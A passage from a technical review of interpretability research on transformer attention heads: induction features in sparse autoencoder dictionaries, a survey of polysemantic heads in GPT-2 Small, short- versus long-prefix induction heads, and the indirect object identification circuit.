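This attribution cannot detect the previous-token head, which the standard account also requires. That head helps determine where the induction head attends, and the method holds attention fixed. To find it, the researchers used activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. They took a text that contained "motherboard" and later "mother", and made a second version with "chalkboard" in place of "motherboard". In the second version, the later "mother" has no earlier match followed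 by "board", so the feature does not activate.

They then swapped the outputs of the layer 0 heads between the two runs, one head at a time, at the position of the first "board". The output of head 0.2 was necessary for the feature to activate. On random text, this head attends to the previous token, so it can pass information to the induction head about whether "mother" or "chalk" came before "board". The experiment used a single text, and the researchers did not work out the rest of the circuit.

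### Searching for the rest of the family

If the dictionary has a feature for "board", it should have similar features for other tokens. Kissane and colleagues searched for them by using weight-based head attribution to select every feature with a share of at least 60% in head 1.6. That is nearly five times the share each head would have if the attribution were split evenly among the layer's eight heads. The search found 586 more candidates.

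A large share in an induction head does not prove that a feature has anything to do with induction, so they also tested how each candidate behaves:

1. Find the token B whose logit the feature raises most.
2. Take 200 random passages that contain B, and look at each token A that comes directly before it.
3. Check that the feature is inactive on A when the pair AB first appears, and active on A when the pair appears again.
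4. Pass the feature if it behaves as expected more than 60% of the time.

Of the 586 candidates, 450 (77%) passed, compared with only 3 of the 500 control features, which had less than 10% of their weight in head 1.6. The weights of a single head are thus enough to find hundreds of features that behave the same way, without anyone reading examples.

Kissane and colleagues put the family at about 5% of the features that ever activate. That figure matches the 586 candidates, but the 450 that passed make up about 3.6%.

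Both numbers are rough, and the researchers expected many errors in each direction. The search would miss induction features that belong mainly to other heads, and head 1.4 also does some induction on random tokens. The search also ignored features with between 10% and 60% of their weight in head 1.6. If 10,000 features have as little weight in head 1.6 as the controls, the controls' pass rate of 0.6% would mean another 60 induction features. The test also doesn't check that the information came from an earlier B, and the researchers suggested adding direct feature attribution to a later version to check this.

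They also replaced the output of head 1.6 with its average, and 443 of the 450 features stopped activating. This adds little independent support, because they had selected the features for their large share in that head. The more surprising result concerned features that failed the induction test. Three of them predict parts of computer code, and on the tokens where they activate, the model's loss depends on head 1.6 much more than on head 1.0, which served as a control:

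| What the feature predicts | Loss, intact model | Loss without head 1.6 | Loss without head 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain punctuation | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Underscores, mostly in variable names | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Variable names | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

The researchers concluded that head 1.6 is polysemantic and that induction is only one of its functions. The strongest evidence is the features for punctuation and underscores. The feature for variable names may reflect a looser kind of induction that a test on exact pairs would miss, because predicting a variable name often means repeating an earlier one.

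### One feature per token

The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and an induction head can copy any of them. The 450 features that passed cover less than 1% of the vocabulary. If every token needs its own induction feature, the dictionary would need at least 50,000 features for this family alone, about three times its actual size. Kissane and colleagues warned that dictionaries for larger models may have to be extremely wide if many families need one feature per token.

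One such family is feasible. *VASAE* (2026) describes a dictionary for the residual stream with exactly one feature slot per vocabulary item, and other researchers have trained dictionaries of a million features. But ten families with a feature for every token would need half a million features in each layer, and most of those would be for rare tokens that the training data hardly ever repeat.

Another way to save space is to take token information out of the dictionary. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) adds a lookup table that supplies a fixed vector for the current token, so the features have to represent only what the context adds. This would not help much with induction, because the current token does not determine what the head writes. At the second "black", the table supplies a vector for "black", but the head writes "board".

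A combination of features can also identify a token. With one active feature per token, 50,000 tokens need 50,000 features. If each token activates a different pair, 320 features are enough, because they form 51,040 pairs. The sparsity penalty discourages using pairs, since every prediction then needs two active features, but a dictionary with fewer features than tokens has to share features between tokens.

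*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a small study of a different model, shows that shared features can work. It used separate dictionaries for the query and key vectors of an induction head in attn-only-2l, a two-layer model without MLP layers. The query dictionary had 1,050 live features and the key dictionary had 215. Many features stood for groups of tokens, such as "the previous token was 'is', 'are' or 'become'". With the reconstructed queries and keys, the model could still continue a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens, with slightly less confidence than with the original vectors.

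The saving reduced sparsity, with 92 key features active at once on average, but the model did not always need most of them. In a text about Mr and Mrs Dursley, it gave a probability of 0.88 to "urs" as the correct continuation of "Mr D". Removing the one key feature for "the previous token was 'D'" reduced the probability to 0.008, while keeping only that key feature gave 0.78. Common tokens can therefore have their own features, while rarer tokens share features.

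Queries and keys determine which earlier token the head finds, while the "board" feature represents what the head copies. Features on the output side can also be shared between tokens. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, found a large family of induction features in GPT-2 Small, including one that promotes single capital letters. In a text that mentions "WebM" twice, this feature activates on the second "Web" and raises the logit of "M". Most of its activation came from features at the first "M", the largest of which contributed 35%. But if the feature promotes capital letters in general, other features must help specify which letter comes next. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, also found some induction units for single tokens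 and others for whole groups, such as last names.

### One operation or hundreds of units

The 450 features in this family could all come from one simple mechanism, rather than from 450 separate things the model has learned. The OV circuit of an induction head is one linear map, which the head applies to whatever it attends to, so it writes a different vector for "board" than for "dash". A sparse autoencoder receives only these outputs, so it gives frequent ones their own directions. It would therefore learn many features even from a head that copied every token by the same rule.

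Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues similarly argue in *Progress on Attention* that a single copying feature with many dimensions would appear as a cluster of one-dimensional features that share an attention pattern.

The geometry fits this explanation. Head 1.6 outputs only 64 numbers, and all the candidates have most of their weight in that slice. At most 64 directions there can be at right angles to one another, so hundreds of features must overlap and need not be independent parts of the head.

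Deleting the "board" feature cannot show whether the model has a separate mechanism for each token or one mechanism that copies them all. The deletion would mainly harm predictions of "board" in both cases, because even with a single copying mechanism, it removes only what that mechanism wrote in this case. The number of features is not a reliable guide either, because a feature in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one, as Barez and colleagues note.

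Some newer methods use operations instead of features as their basic units. Barez and colleagues describe one that replaces an MLP layer with a sparse mixture of linear maps, so that a single unit can represent "add 3" instead of needing a separate feature for each possible result. The corresponding unit for an induction head would be "copy the attended token". If a head did nothing else, its OV circuit would already be that unit. Head 1.6 also helps predict code, so its weights would first have to be separated by function.

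Evidence for separate units would have to show that the head treats tokens differently. For example, it might copy "board" after a single matching token but copy "dash" only after a longer match. The automatic search could not detect this because it counted any repeated pair as induction and did not record how much of the preceding text also matched.

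## Inspecting all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small

Head 1.6 of GELU-2L does induction but also helps to predict computer code. To see how common such mixed heads are, Kissane and colleagues inspected every attention head in GPT-2 Small, a model with six times as many layers. Robert Krzyzanowski, one of the two lead authors, did the inspection. The procedure for each head was:

1. Rank the features in the layer's dictionary by the head's weight-based share of each one.
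2. Take the ten features with the highest shares.
3. Interpret each one from its top passages and attributions, as in the ratings of random features.
4. Group the features that belong together, and infer the head's role or roles from the groups.

This covers at most 1,440 of the roughly 344,000 features in the 12 dictionaries, or 0.4%. These are the features that most clearly belong to one head. The highest-ranked feature for head 7.9, for example, has 49% of its weight on that head, about six times an even share.

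The features became more abstract towards the middle of the model. In layers 0 to 3, most responded to single tokens or pairs of tokens, and the top six features of head 0.1 were all variants of "of". Layers 4 to 9 had more features for grammar and meaning. Eight of the ten features for head 7.9 concerned reasons and justifications, in phrases such as "just because" and "we believe". In head 8.1, all ten features copied a preposition from earlier in the text, a role nobody had described before. In the last layer, the features went back mostly to grammatical adjustments and word completions.

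Krzyzanowski also rediscovered several heads that other researchers had described. All ten features of head 4.11 pointed to a previous-token head, and eight of the ten for head 3.0 pointed to a duplicate-token head, which attends to an earlier copy of the current token. Krzyzanowski mostly did not know in advance which heads others had studied, so the agreement is reasonable evidence that the method works for heads with a clear role.

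### Where induction appears

Seven heads showed some form of induction:

| Head | Role suggested by its top ten features |
| --- | --- |
| 5.1 | Long-prefix induction |
| 5.5 | Induction |
| 6.9 | Induction, in all ten features |
| 7.2 | Non-standard induction |
| 7.10 | Induction |
| 9.9 | Copying, usually of names, with some induction |
| 10.10 | Completing capital letters, possibly by non-standard induction |

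The difference between 5.1 and 5.5 became the starting point for a separate set of experiments.

Kissane and colleagues give two different counts of the known induction heads they recovered in layers 5 and 6. In the text they write that they recovered two of the three, but in their table they list all three (5.1, 5.5 and 6.9). They don't explain the difference, which matters a little because recovering known heads is their main check on the method.

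Reading features can also distinguish between heads that have high induction scores but do different things. *Copy Suppression*, a detailed study of head 10.7, reports that this head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers predict if the token has already appeared in the text. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that 10.7 also has a high induction score. These findings are consistent because the induction heads in earlier layers predict the next token on repeated random tokens, so 10.7 should attend to the same place as they do but lower the logit of the token they predict. The layer 10 dictionary has features that strongly lower the logit of a token from earlier in the text, and 10.7 is the top contributor to them.

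Krzyzanowski described head 4.7 as a weak or non-standard duplicate-token head, but measurements in the same 2026 paper show that it attends mostly to its own position. Both kinds of head can write the identity of the current token, so their features may look alike even though the heads get that information from different positions.

### How many heads have more than one role

Krzyzanowski sorted the heads by how well their ten features fitted together:

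| Result | Heads | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten features related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| Several roles | 118 | 81.9% |

Only the 14 heads in the top row count as plausibly monosemantic, meaning that they may have a single role. The estimate that at least 90% of heads are polysemantic comes from the other 130, which make up 90.3% of the total and include the eight heads with only minor exceptions.

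Kissane and colleagues call the estimate a lower bound because one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has a second role, but ten related features are only weak evidence that it doesn't. If a tenth of a head's features served a second role, a random sample of ten would miss them all 35% of the time.

But the estimate is a lower bound only if the features that look unrelated are in fact unrelated. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the annotator may have missed a pattern, or that the dictionary may have learned a misleading feature. On average, raters could not interpret about 20% of the features in the GPT-2 Small dictionaries. As a rough calculation, suppose every head had one role, and each of its ten features had an independent 20% chance of looking unrelated. Then $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of heads would have ten features that fit together, which is close to the 9.7%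 that Krzyzanowski found.

The same assumptions predict that 68% of heads would have at most two exceptions, but Krzyzanowski found only 22 such heads, or 15%. Unreadable features could therefore explain why so few heads passed the strict test, but probably not why so few passed the looser one. This estimate is rough because the top ten features are not a random sample and their errors may not be independent. Still, "about 85% of heads have more than one role" is a safer reading of the data than "at least 90%".

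### What counts as one role

Both figures depend on how broadly one defines a role. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 detect the text's topic and promote tokens related to it. Krzyzanowski labelled the head polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues note that it could equally be a monosemantic "context" head.

The label "induction" is at least as broad. An induction head's features can predict very different tokens, but they count as one role because the same rule produces them all. This may partly explain why induction heads were so often classed as monosemantic. For five of the seven heads listed above (all except 5.1 and 5.5), the ten features formed a single group. The same was true of only nine of the model's other 137 heads. If someone found an equally simple rule behind the topics in head 5.10, that head would presumably count as monosemantic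 too.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad and colleagues split the computations of known heads into separate directions. They found that even a name-mover head, which copies a name from earlier in the text, has several overlapping subfunctions. If roles were defined narrowly enough, few heads would have only one.

A better approach may be to check which inputs the head's own weights treat as similar. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, did this for two heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. One of them has three behaviours:

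- It links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".
- It links the pieces of a long word.
- It attends from one line break to an earlier one, which helps the model to keep track of line width.

The other head selects the right answer in multiple-choice questions and does something similar in sentiment classification and dialogue. Different features are active in each case, so someone reading a list of its top features could easily think the head has several unrelated roles.

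Luger and colleagues took a feature used by each head, passed it through the head's attention weights, and looked for the features that were then closest to it. For the answer-selection head, the closest features to "correct answer" marked other kinds of relevant content. These features were nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. For the other head, the closest features to a year feature were all about years. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the line-width head is polysemantic. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head is monosemantic, but they checked only a handful of examples.

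They also propose a more direct test: splitting a head into several new heads with one behaviour each and checking that together these reproduce the original. Nobody has yet done this for the line-width head. The estimated share of polysemantic heads in GPT-2 Small therefore still depends on one person's judgement of which features belong together.

### Testing head 10.2 without the dictionary

Kissane and colleagues did test one head directly. The top features of head 10.2 suggested two unrelated roles, copying digits and completing web addresses. They wrote artificial prompts for each:

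- **Digit copying:** a noun and a digit, then some filler text, then the same noun again. The correct next token is the earlier digit.
- **URL completion:** the start of a shortened Twitter link. The model has to predict the random string of characters at the end.

They then deleted the output of each layer 10 head in turn and measured the average increase in the model's loss. Deleting 10.2 caused the largest increase on both sets of prompts. This test does not use the dictionary, so the two roles are not just a product of how the autoencoder divided up the head's output.

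The digit prompts have the same form as short-prefix induction, since one repeated token identifies what comes next. So head 10.2 may do a limited kind of induction, although Krzyzanowski did not list it as an induction head. The random string in a link has no earlier copy, so the head must be doing something else there. The features for this task favour fragments that commonly appear in such strings.

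One weakness is that the researchers deleted each head by setting its output to zero. If later layers rely on a large constant part of a head's output, deleting the head would increase the loss on almost any text. A third task on which deleting 10.2 made little difference would help rule this out. The researchers also tried to confirm the roles of other heads using ordinary web text, but the results were messier, partly because their first descriptions of the roles were too broad. The deletion experiment is good evidence that 10.2 contributes to two different tasks, but it can't confirm the figure for all 144 heads.

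### What the ranking leaves out

The ranking favours features whose weight is concentrated in a single head. A feature with its weight spread evenly over all 12 heads in a layer would almost never reach any head's top ten. The survey can therefore find heads with several roles, but it is poorly suited to finding roles shared across heads.

Even for a single head, the top ten features may not account for most of what the head does. The ranking doesn't account for how often a feature activates, how strongly, or how much it affects the model's predictions, so a feature that activates once in a million tokens can outrank one that activates in every paragraph. Some heads also lack features of their own. The long-range context features that Krzyzanowski found for head 1.8 had very little of their weight in that head, so they are weak evidence about what it does.

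The researchers compared the ranking with one based on activations, which measures how much of a feature's variance each head explains. The two rankings were correlated in the heads they checked, but the top features did not match well for a few heads, such as 8.5. They recommend the activation-based ranking for any replication, though it takes more computation.

No second annotator checked the groupings, so nobody knows how often two people would agree on them. The survey also doesn't measure how much of a head's behaviour each label explains. The explanation in *Copy Suppression* accounts for 76.9% of the impact of head 10.7, but it required a detailed study of that one head, which would be hard to repeat for all 144. The survey's labels are better treated as hypotheses to test, and the label for head 5.1 led directly to a test.

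### A misreading of the 90% figure

The April 2025 version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, by He and colleagues, wrongly cites the survey for "failed interpretation attempts for more than 90% heads in GPT-2". Krzyzanowski interpreted the heads' features and estimated from them that over 90% of heads do at least two tasks. A person can still describe what a head does when it has two roles, such as copying digits and completing links.

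He and colleagues use the figure as evidence for attention superposition, the hypothesis that a layer has more attention behaviours than heads. The correct figure gives the hypothesis some support, because it suggests that many heads have several roles. But Luger and colleagues point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. A neuron writes along only one direction, so if it has two meanings, the model needs other neurons to distinguish them. But a head in GPT-2 Small outputs 64 numbers, so it can write unrelated information in different directions that later layers can read separately.

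The survey also concerned what heads write, while He and colleagues made a claim about where heads attend. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied attention patterns directly in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention weights from the text alone, and chose the best program for each head. For GPT-2 Small, the predicted and real weights overlapped by 69% on average. If the weights in both patterns sum to one, a head with this score has about 82% of its attention where the program predicts.

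That result is much better than a 90% failure rate would suggest, but the texts were simple children's stories. Many of the best programs also mainly attend to the first token, which is where a head usually attends when it has nothing to match. When Hayes and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on reasoning tasks, replacing the best-matched heads with programs had almost the same effect as deleting them, until they had replaced about half of all the heads. So for many heads, a program can predict most of the attention but miss the cases where the head does something useful.

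## Two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small: short and long prefixes

Krzyzanowski's survey labelled head 5.5 as an induction head and head 5.1 as a long-prefix induction head. Kissane and colleagues then tested whether this difference was real, using experiments that did not involve the autoencoder. If two heads that look redundant need different amounts of matching text, both may be useful to the model.

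The prefix length is the number of consecutive tokens just before the prediction that match earlier text. The prefix length is one in "A B ... A", where a head doing short-prefix induction predicts B. Long-prefix induction requires two or more matching tokens, as in "A B C ... A B", where the head predicts C.

The two heads make a good comparison because they are in the same layer and read the same residual stream, so any difference in where they attend must come from their own weights.

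### Two features that predict the same hyphen

The layer 5 dictionary contains two features for "a hyphen is next by induction". Feature 19293 belongs mainly to head 5.1, and feature 35744 to head 5.5. To find the prefix length for each activation, the researchers took the source token that contributed most, which was normally the earlier hyphen. They compared the tokens before that token with the tokens leading up to the current position.

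All the top examples for 5.1's feature had at least two matching tokens. In the strongest one, four tokens matched: a full stop, a quotation mark, "Stop" and "victim". For 5.5's feature, almost all the top examples matched in only one token, such as "center".

Top examples could be misleading, because if every induction head attends more strongly when more of the text matches, the strongest activations of any induction feature will tend to have long prefixes. The feature from head 5.5 acts as a control, since its top examples mostly had short prefixes.

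Still, this one pair of features only suggested a hypothesis about the heads, which the researchers then had to test on the model itself.

### Attention at different prefix lengths

They first generated sequences of random tokens with repeats of different prefix lengths and measured each head's induction score at each length. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with one matching token, but its score rose sharply to above 0.7 with longer prefixes. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one matching token and rose only a little further.

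The usual induction test would barely show this difference, because only the first token in the second copy of a block has a prefix length of one. With a block of 25 tokens, a head that scores 0.3 on that token and 0.7 on the rest averages 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a head that scores 0.7 throughout.

The researchers also measured direct logit attribution, the amount a head's output raises a token's logit without passing through later layers. Head 5.1's contribution to the correct next token rose sharply once the prefix was long, while head 5.5's stayed roughly constant.

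This result is only partly independent of the induction scores. A head's OV circuit is the same at every prefix length, so a head that attends more to a token also writes it more strongly. But the result rules out that head 5.1 attends to the right token and then writes nothing useful.

### Breaking a match in real text

Random tokens are unlike anything in the training data, so the researchers also looked for cases of long-prefix induction in real text. In each one, they replaced the second matching token from the end with a random token. In "A B C ... A B", they would replace an A, so that only B still matches.

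The change cut head 5.1's average induction score from 0.55 to 0.05. Head 5.5 still had an average score of 0.43.

This is the strongest of the tests because the edit is small and leaves the current token, the token to copy and the distance between them unchanged. If the random token had simply confused the model, it should have disrupted head 5.5 as well. The first test showed the same dependence with random tokens, where there is no meaning to disrupt, which is evidence that 5.1 responds to the match between tokens and not to what "victim" means after "Stop".

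The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, from attention to prefix length. In a random sample of training text, they found the places where each head put a substantial share of its attention on some token (a threshold of 0.3, though other thresholds gave similar results) and checked the prefix length there. Head 5.1 mostly attended to long-prefix matches, and head 5.5 mostly to one-token matches.

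The result for 5.1 is more informative, because a head that attends mostly to long matches has to ignore many short ones. Short matches are much more common in ordinary text, since words such as "the" keep recurring in new contexts. A head that responded equally to every match would therefore attend mostly to one-token matches, as 5.5 does.

### How a head can match two tokens

In the standard account of induction, the hyphen's position holds a copy of only one earlier token, "victim". For a two-token match, it also has to hold information about "Stop".

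D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer transformer can do this with a single induction head. Several heads in the first layer each copy a token from a fixed distance back: one token back, two tokens back, and so on. The induction head at the current position $T$ then gives each earlier position $j$ the score

$$s_j = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\,[\,x_{T-r+1} = x_{j-r}\,]$$

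The bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The term for $r=1$ compares the current token with the token before position $j$, as in ordinary induction. The term for $r=2$ compares the token before the current one with the token two places before $j$. The weights $\beta_r$ set how much each match counts.

Attention is proportional to $e^{s_j}$, so each extra match multiplies the attention weight by $e^{\beta_r}$. The first token of the text has a fixed score, regardless of matches.

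D'Angelo and colleagues also trained small transformers to see whether they would learn this. The training sequences used a vocabulary of five tokens, and each token's probabilities depended on the two tokens before it. In the models they inspected, one first-layer head copied the previous token and another copied the token two positions back. The second-layer head gave the most weight to contexts where both tokens matched and some to contexts where only one did. In the task where contexts with the same last token tended to have similar continuations, a match on the most recent token got more weight than a match on the older one.

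GPT-2 Small could also pass the information along in two steps, since it has a previous-token head in layer 2 and another in layer 4. The layer 2 head could copy "Stop" to "victim", and the layer 4 head could then copy both tokens to the hyphen. Kissane and colleagues did not trace how the information reaches head 5.1.

### One sequence through both heads

Suppose a text contains "Stop victim-blaming" and later "Stop victim", and nothing else repeats. Each word is one token, and so is the hyphen. The scoring rule above starts every position with a weight of 1 and multiplies that weight for each match. Let the other positions have a total weight of 100, most of it on the first token.

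The multipliers below are invented, but they reproduce the three scores from the experiment on real text (0.55, 0.05 and 0.43):

| | Head like 5.1 | Head like 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplier if the current token matches | 5 | 75 |
| Multiplier if the token before it matches | 24 | 2 |
| **Original text: "Stop victim"** | | |
| Weight on the earlier hyphen | 5 × 24 = 120 | 75 × 2 = 150 |
| Attention to the hyphen | 120/220 = 0.55 | 150/250 = 0.60 |
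| **Changed text: "purple victim"** | | |
| Weight on the earlier hyphen | 5 | 75 |
| Attention to the hyphen | 5/105 = 0.05 | 75/175 = 0.43 |

In the original text, both heads attend mostly to the hyphen and raise its logit. Replacing "Stop" with "purple" removes one of the hyphen's two matches. The head like 5.5 still attends to the hyphen fairly strongly, but the head like 5.1 puts nearly all its attention elsewhere, mainly on the first token, and so writes very little.

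A head can behave like 5.1 with an ordinary matching rule. For example, a head could have both multipliers equal to 10. If the other positions have a total weight of 100, its attention is 0.09 with one match and 0.50 with two, which looks like long-prefix induction. If their total weight is only 5, its attention is 0.67 with one match and 0.95 with two, which looks like short-prefix induction. The matching rule is the same in both cases, and only the competition from the first token differs. "Short-prefix" and "long-prefix" therefore describe how a head behaves, and the two kinds of head may share one mechanism.

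### Long prefixes in two-layer models

Researchers at Redwood Research had already found long-prefix induction in small two-layer models. In Adam Scherlis's replication, published by Olsson and colleagues, two-token matches accounted for 10% of the induction head's effect beyond what one-token matches explained. These models often had only one induction head, so the same head must have handled both prefix lengths.

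In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues studied a two-layer model with two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6. To test a claim about which inputs a head uses, they run the model on a text but replace every input the claim treats as irrelevant with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the claim is right, the model's loss on each token should not change. A claim scores 100% if the loss does not change at all, and 0% if the claim does no better than treating everything the two heads read as irrelevant.

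They began with the textbook account and added to it in stages:

| What the claim allows the induction heads to use | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The textbook inputs: the current token, the token to copy, and the output of the previous-token head | 28.2% |
| The same tokens, including copies that arrive through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Up to three tokens on each side of the match | 55.2% |
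| Also the identity of the attended token, when head 1.5 decides where to attend | 73.5% |

The evidence for long-prefix induction is the modest gain of 6.6 percentage points in the third row. Three tokens was the shortest window that worked well. The extra information probably came from head 0.6, which attends to several recent tokens at once. In D'Angelo and colleagues' models, by contrast, each copying head handles one exact distance. A head that blends several recent tokens may support only an approximate match.

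The last row covers a different behaviour, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting. Head 1.5 also attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, whether or not the text before them matches. So the two induction heads were not identical, even in this small model.

Kissane and colleagues cite this study as having found long-prefix induction in both heads, in contrast to the specialisation they found in GPT-2 Small. The scores above don't quite establish that both heads do this, because each score covers the two heads together, and one head could account for most of the gain from longer matches. Plotting induction score against prefix length for each head would show whether both do.

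Kissane and Krzyzanowski did not know about this work when they noticed the pattern in 5.1's features. The autoencoder led them to a behaviour that others had found by a different method, which counts in the autoencoder's favour.

### A study that found no clear difference

*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, the small study that trained dictionaries on queries and keys, reports no clear difference between the induction heads of GPT-2 Small. This does not directly contradict the results for 5.1 and 5.5, because the study compared 5.1 with 5.7, which Kissane and colleagues do not count among the induction heads in layer 5. It also did not measure how attention changes with prefix length.

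The dictionaries were also poor. For head 5.1, only 800 of the 8,192 query features activated. On the prompt "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", the real head put 0.63 of its attention on "urs", the token that followed the earlier "D". With the reconstructed vectors, this fell to 0.13. A dictionary this inaccurate could easily hide a subtle difference between heads. The author had two weeks for the whole project and describes this part as exploratory, so the result is very weak evidence against specialisation.

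The 0.63 is higher than expected, because only one token matches exactly. The final "D" follows "Mr", while the earlier one follows "Mrs". Head 5.1's scores of below 0.3 on random tokens and 0.05 on the altered text suggest that it should attend only weakly to such a match. The simplest explanation is that it treats "Mr" as a near match for "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues often found induction heads that match several preceding tokens approximately, and 5.1 may be another.

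A single short prompt can't establish this, since there were few other tokens to compete for attention. But it points to a limit of the main experiments. They replaced a token with a random one, which removes near matches along with exact ones, so they can't show how exact the second match has to be. Replacing "Stop" with "End" in some texts and with "purple" in others could test this.

### Two kinds of head or a sliding scale

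Kissane's group also ran the random-token test on the larger GPT-2 Medium and saw signs of both short-prefix and long-prefix heads. The division may therefore not be limited to one pair of heads, but they did not investigate this further.

A much larger survey suggests that heads fall on a continuous scale. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on passages from four novels. For each head, Oskin divided its attention to tokens that follow a match by its average attention at the same distance. A ratio of 1 means the match makes no difference.

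Of the 107 heads with a ratio of at least 3 for one-token matches, 101 attended at least 1.5 times as strongly when the match was longer. Five showed little change, and one attended less. A selection of heads shows how much the increase varied:

| Head | One matching token | Two | Three or more | Increase from one to two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18.0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 | 8.5 times |
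| 20.6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 | 7.5 times |
| 18.2 | 15.9 | 79.7 | 86.1 | 5.0 times |
| 17.26 | 5.1 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 3.9 times |
| 19.17 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 12.0 | 2.4 times |
| All heads | 1.7 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 2.2 times |

Oskin gives these figures for 13 heads that are especially useful for predicting what the model will copy. Their increases from one matching token to two range from about 2 to 8.5 times, with no obvious gap dividing the heads into two kinds. Nearly all induction-like heads in this model respond more strongly to longer matches, and they differ mainly in the size of this effect.

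For most of these heads, a third matching token adds little. This fits the scoring rule of D'Angelo and colleagues only if tokens further back count for much less, or if the attention is already close to its maximum.

The measurements on Mistral-7B are observational. Two passages in a novel that share two words are also more likely to share a topic or a speaker, and a head might be responding to that instead. The experiments with altered texts on GPT-2 Small are better evidence of cause and effect, but they cover only two heads. Those two may be far apart on a continuum, with other heads in between.

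Factors other than prefix length also affect which earlier occurrence a head copies from. Oskin compared the most useful copying heads in Mistral-7B with a rule that picks the occurrence with the longest match. The heads and the rule selected the same occurrence only about half the time. When the heads were right and the rule was wrong, the heads' occurrence usually had no matching tokens before the current one. It often came from the same scene or concerned the same person or thing.

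### How much redundancy remains

The experiments show that heads 5.1 and 5.5 overlap but are not duplicates. Both attend to the right token when the matching prefix is long, but 5.1 contributes little when it is short.

That arrangement could be useful because it strengthens the prediction when there is more evidence for it. As a rough illustration, if each head's induction score is how strongly it writes the predicted token, the two heads contribute at most 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 after one matching token and at least 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 after a longer match. Two copies of head 5.5 would contribute about 1.4 in both cases. A single head has less room to strengthen the prediction, because its attention cannot exceed 1 and 5.5 already reaches 0.7 after one match.

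Longer matches are better evidence, but they can still lead to wrong predictions. In one text from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a band plays "the Newport Folk Festival and the Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", two tokens match and induction predicts "Folk", but the next word is "Jazz".

Kissane and colleagues measured where the two heads attend and what they write directly, but did not test whether the model benefits from having both by removing one and measuring the model's loss on short and long matches. If 5.1 has a distinct use, deleting it should mainly harm predictions after long matches. If 5.5 or later induction heads compensate for its removal, 5.1 may be largely unnecessary even though it behaves differently.

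How much of the wider puzzle this pair could explain depends on the number of induction heads, and counts vary with the method. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) finds three to six heads in the induction circuit of a GPT-2 Small reproduction, depending on the threshold. It finds 11 in a model with 410 million parameters, but three or four in models that use about a billion. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30, score at least 0.3 on repeated random tokens.

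A division between short and long prefixes could explain much of the apparent redundancy in a model that relies on only three or four induction heads. With 30 heads, each category would still contain many. Even in GPT-2 Small, Krzyzanowski found signs of induction in five heads outside layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues did not report how those heads respond to prefix length. Some may nearly duplicate 5.1 or 5.5, while others may differ in what they copy or what they write about it.

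## What induction layers write about a repeated name

In the experiments so far, induction heads raised the logit of the token they copied. In one well-studied task, later heads in GPT-2 Small instead use the output of its induction heads to predict which of two names comes next.

The task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John handed the basket to" with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research called this indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. GPT-2 Small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

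Ordinary induction doesn't give the answer. At the second "John", an induction head attends to the token after the first "John" and so should predict "and". Yet Wang and colleagues found that induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 affect the answer, through three steps:

1. At the second "John", the induction heads and two duplicate-token heads write that the name is a repeat, along with some information about where it first occurred.
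2. At the final "to", four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and copy this information. They are called S-inhibition heads because they reduce later heads' attention to the subject, "John".
3. Name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.

### The positional signal

The S-inhibition heads pass on a token signal (which name is repeated) and a positional signal (where it first occurred). Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Swapping the names in "John and Mary", for example, inverts the positional signal but leaves the token signal alone. The logit differences were:

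| Token signal | Original position | Inverted position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These values are close to $2.31p + 0.99t$, where $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position matters more than twice as much as the token, and inverting the position alone makes the model prefer "John".

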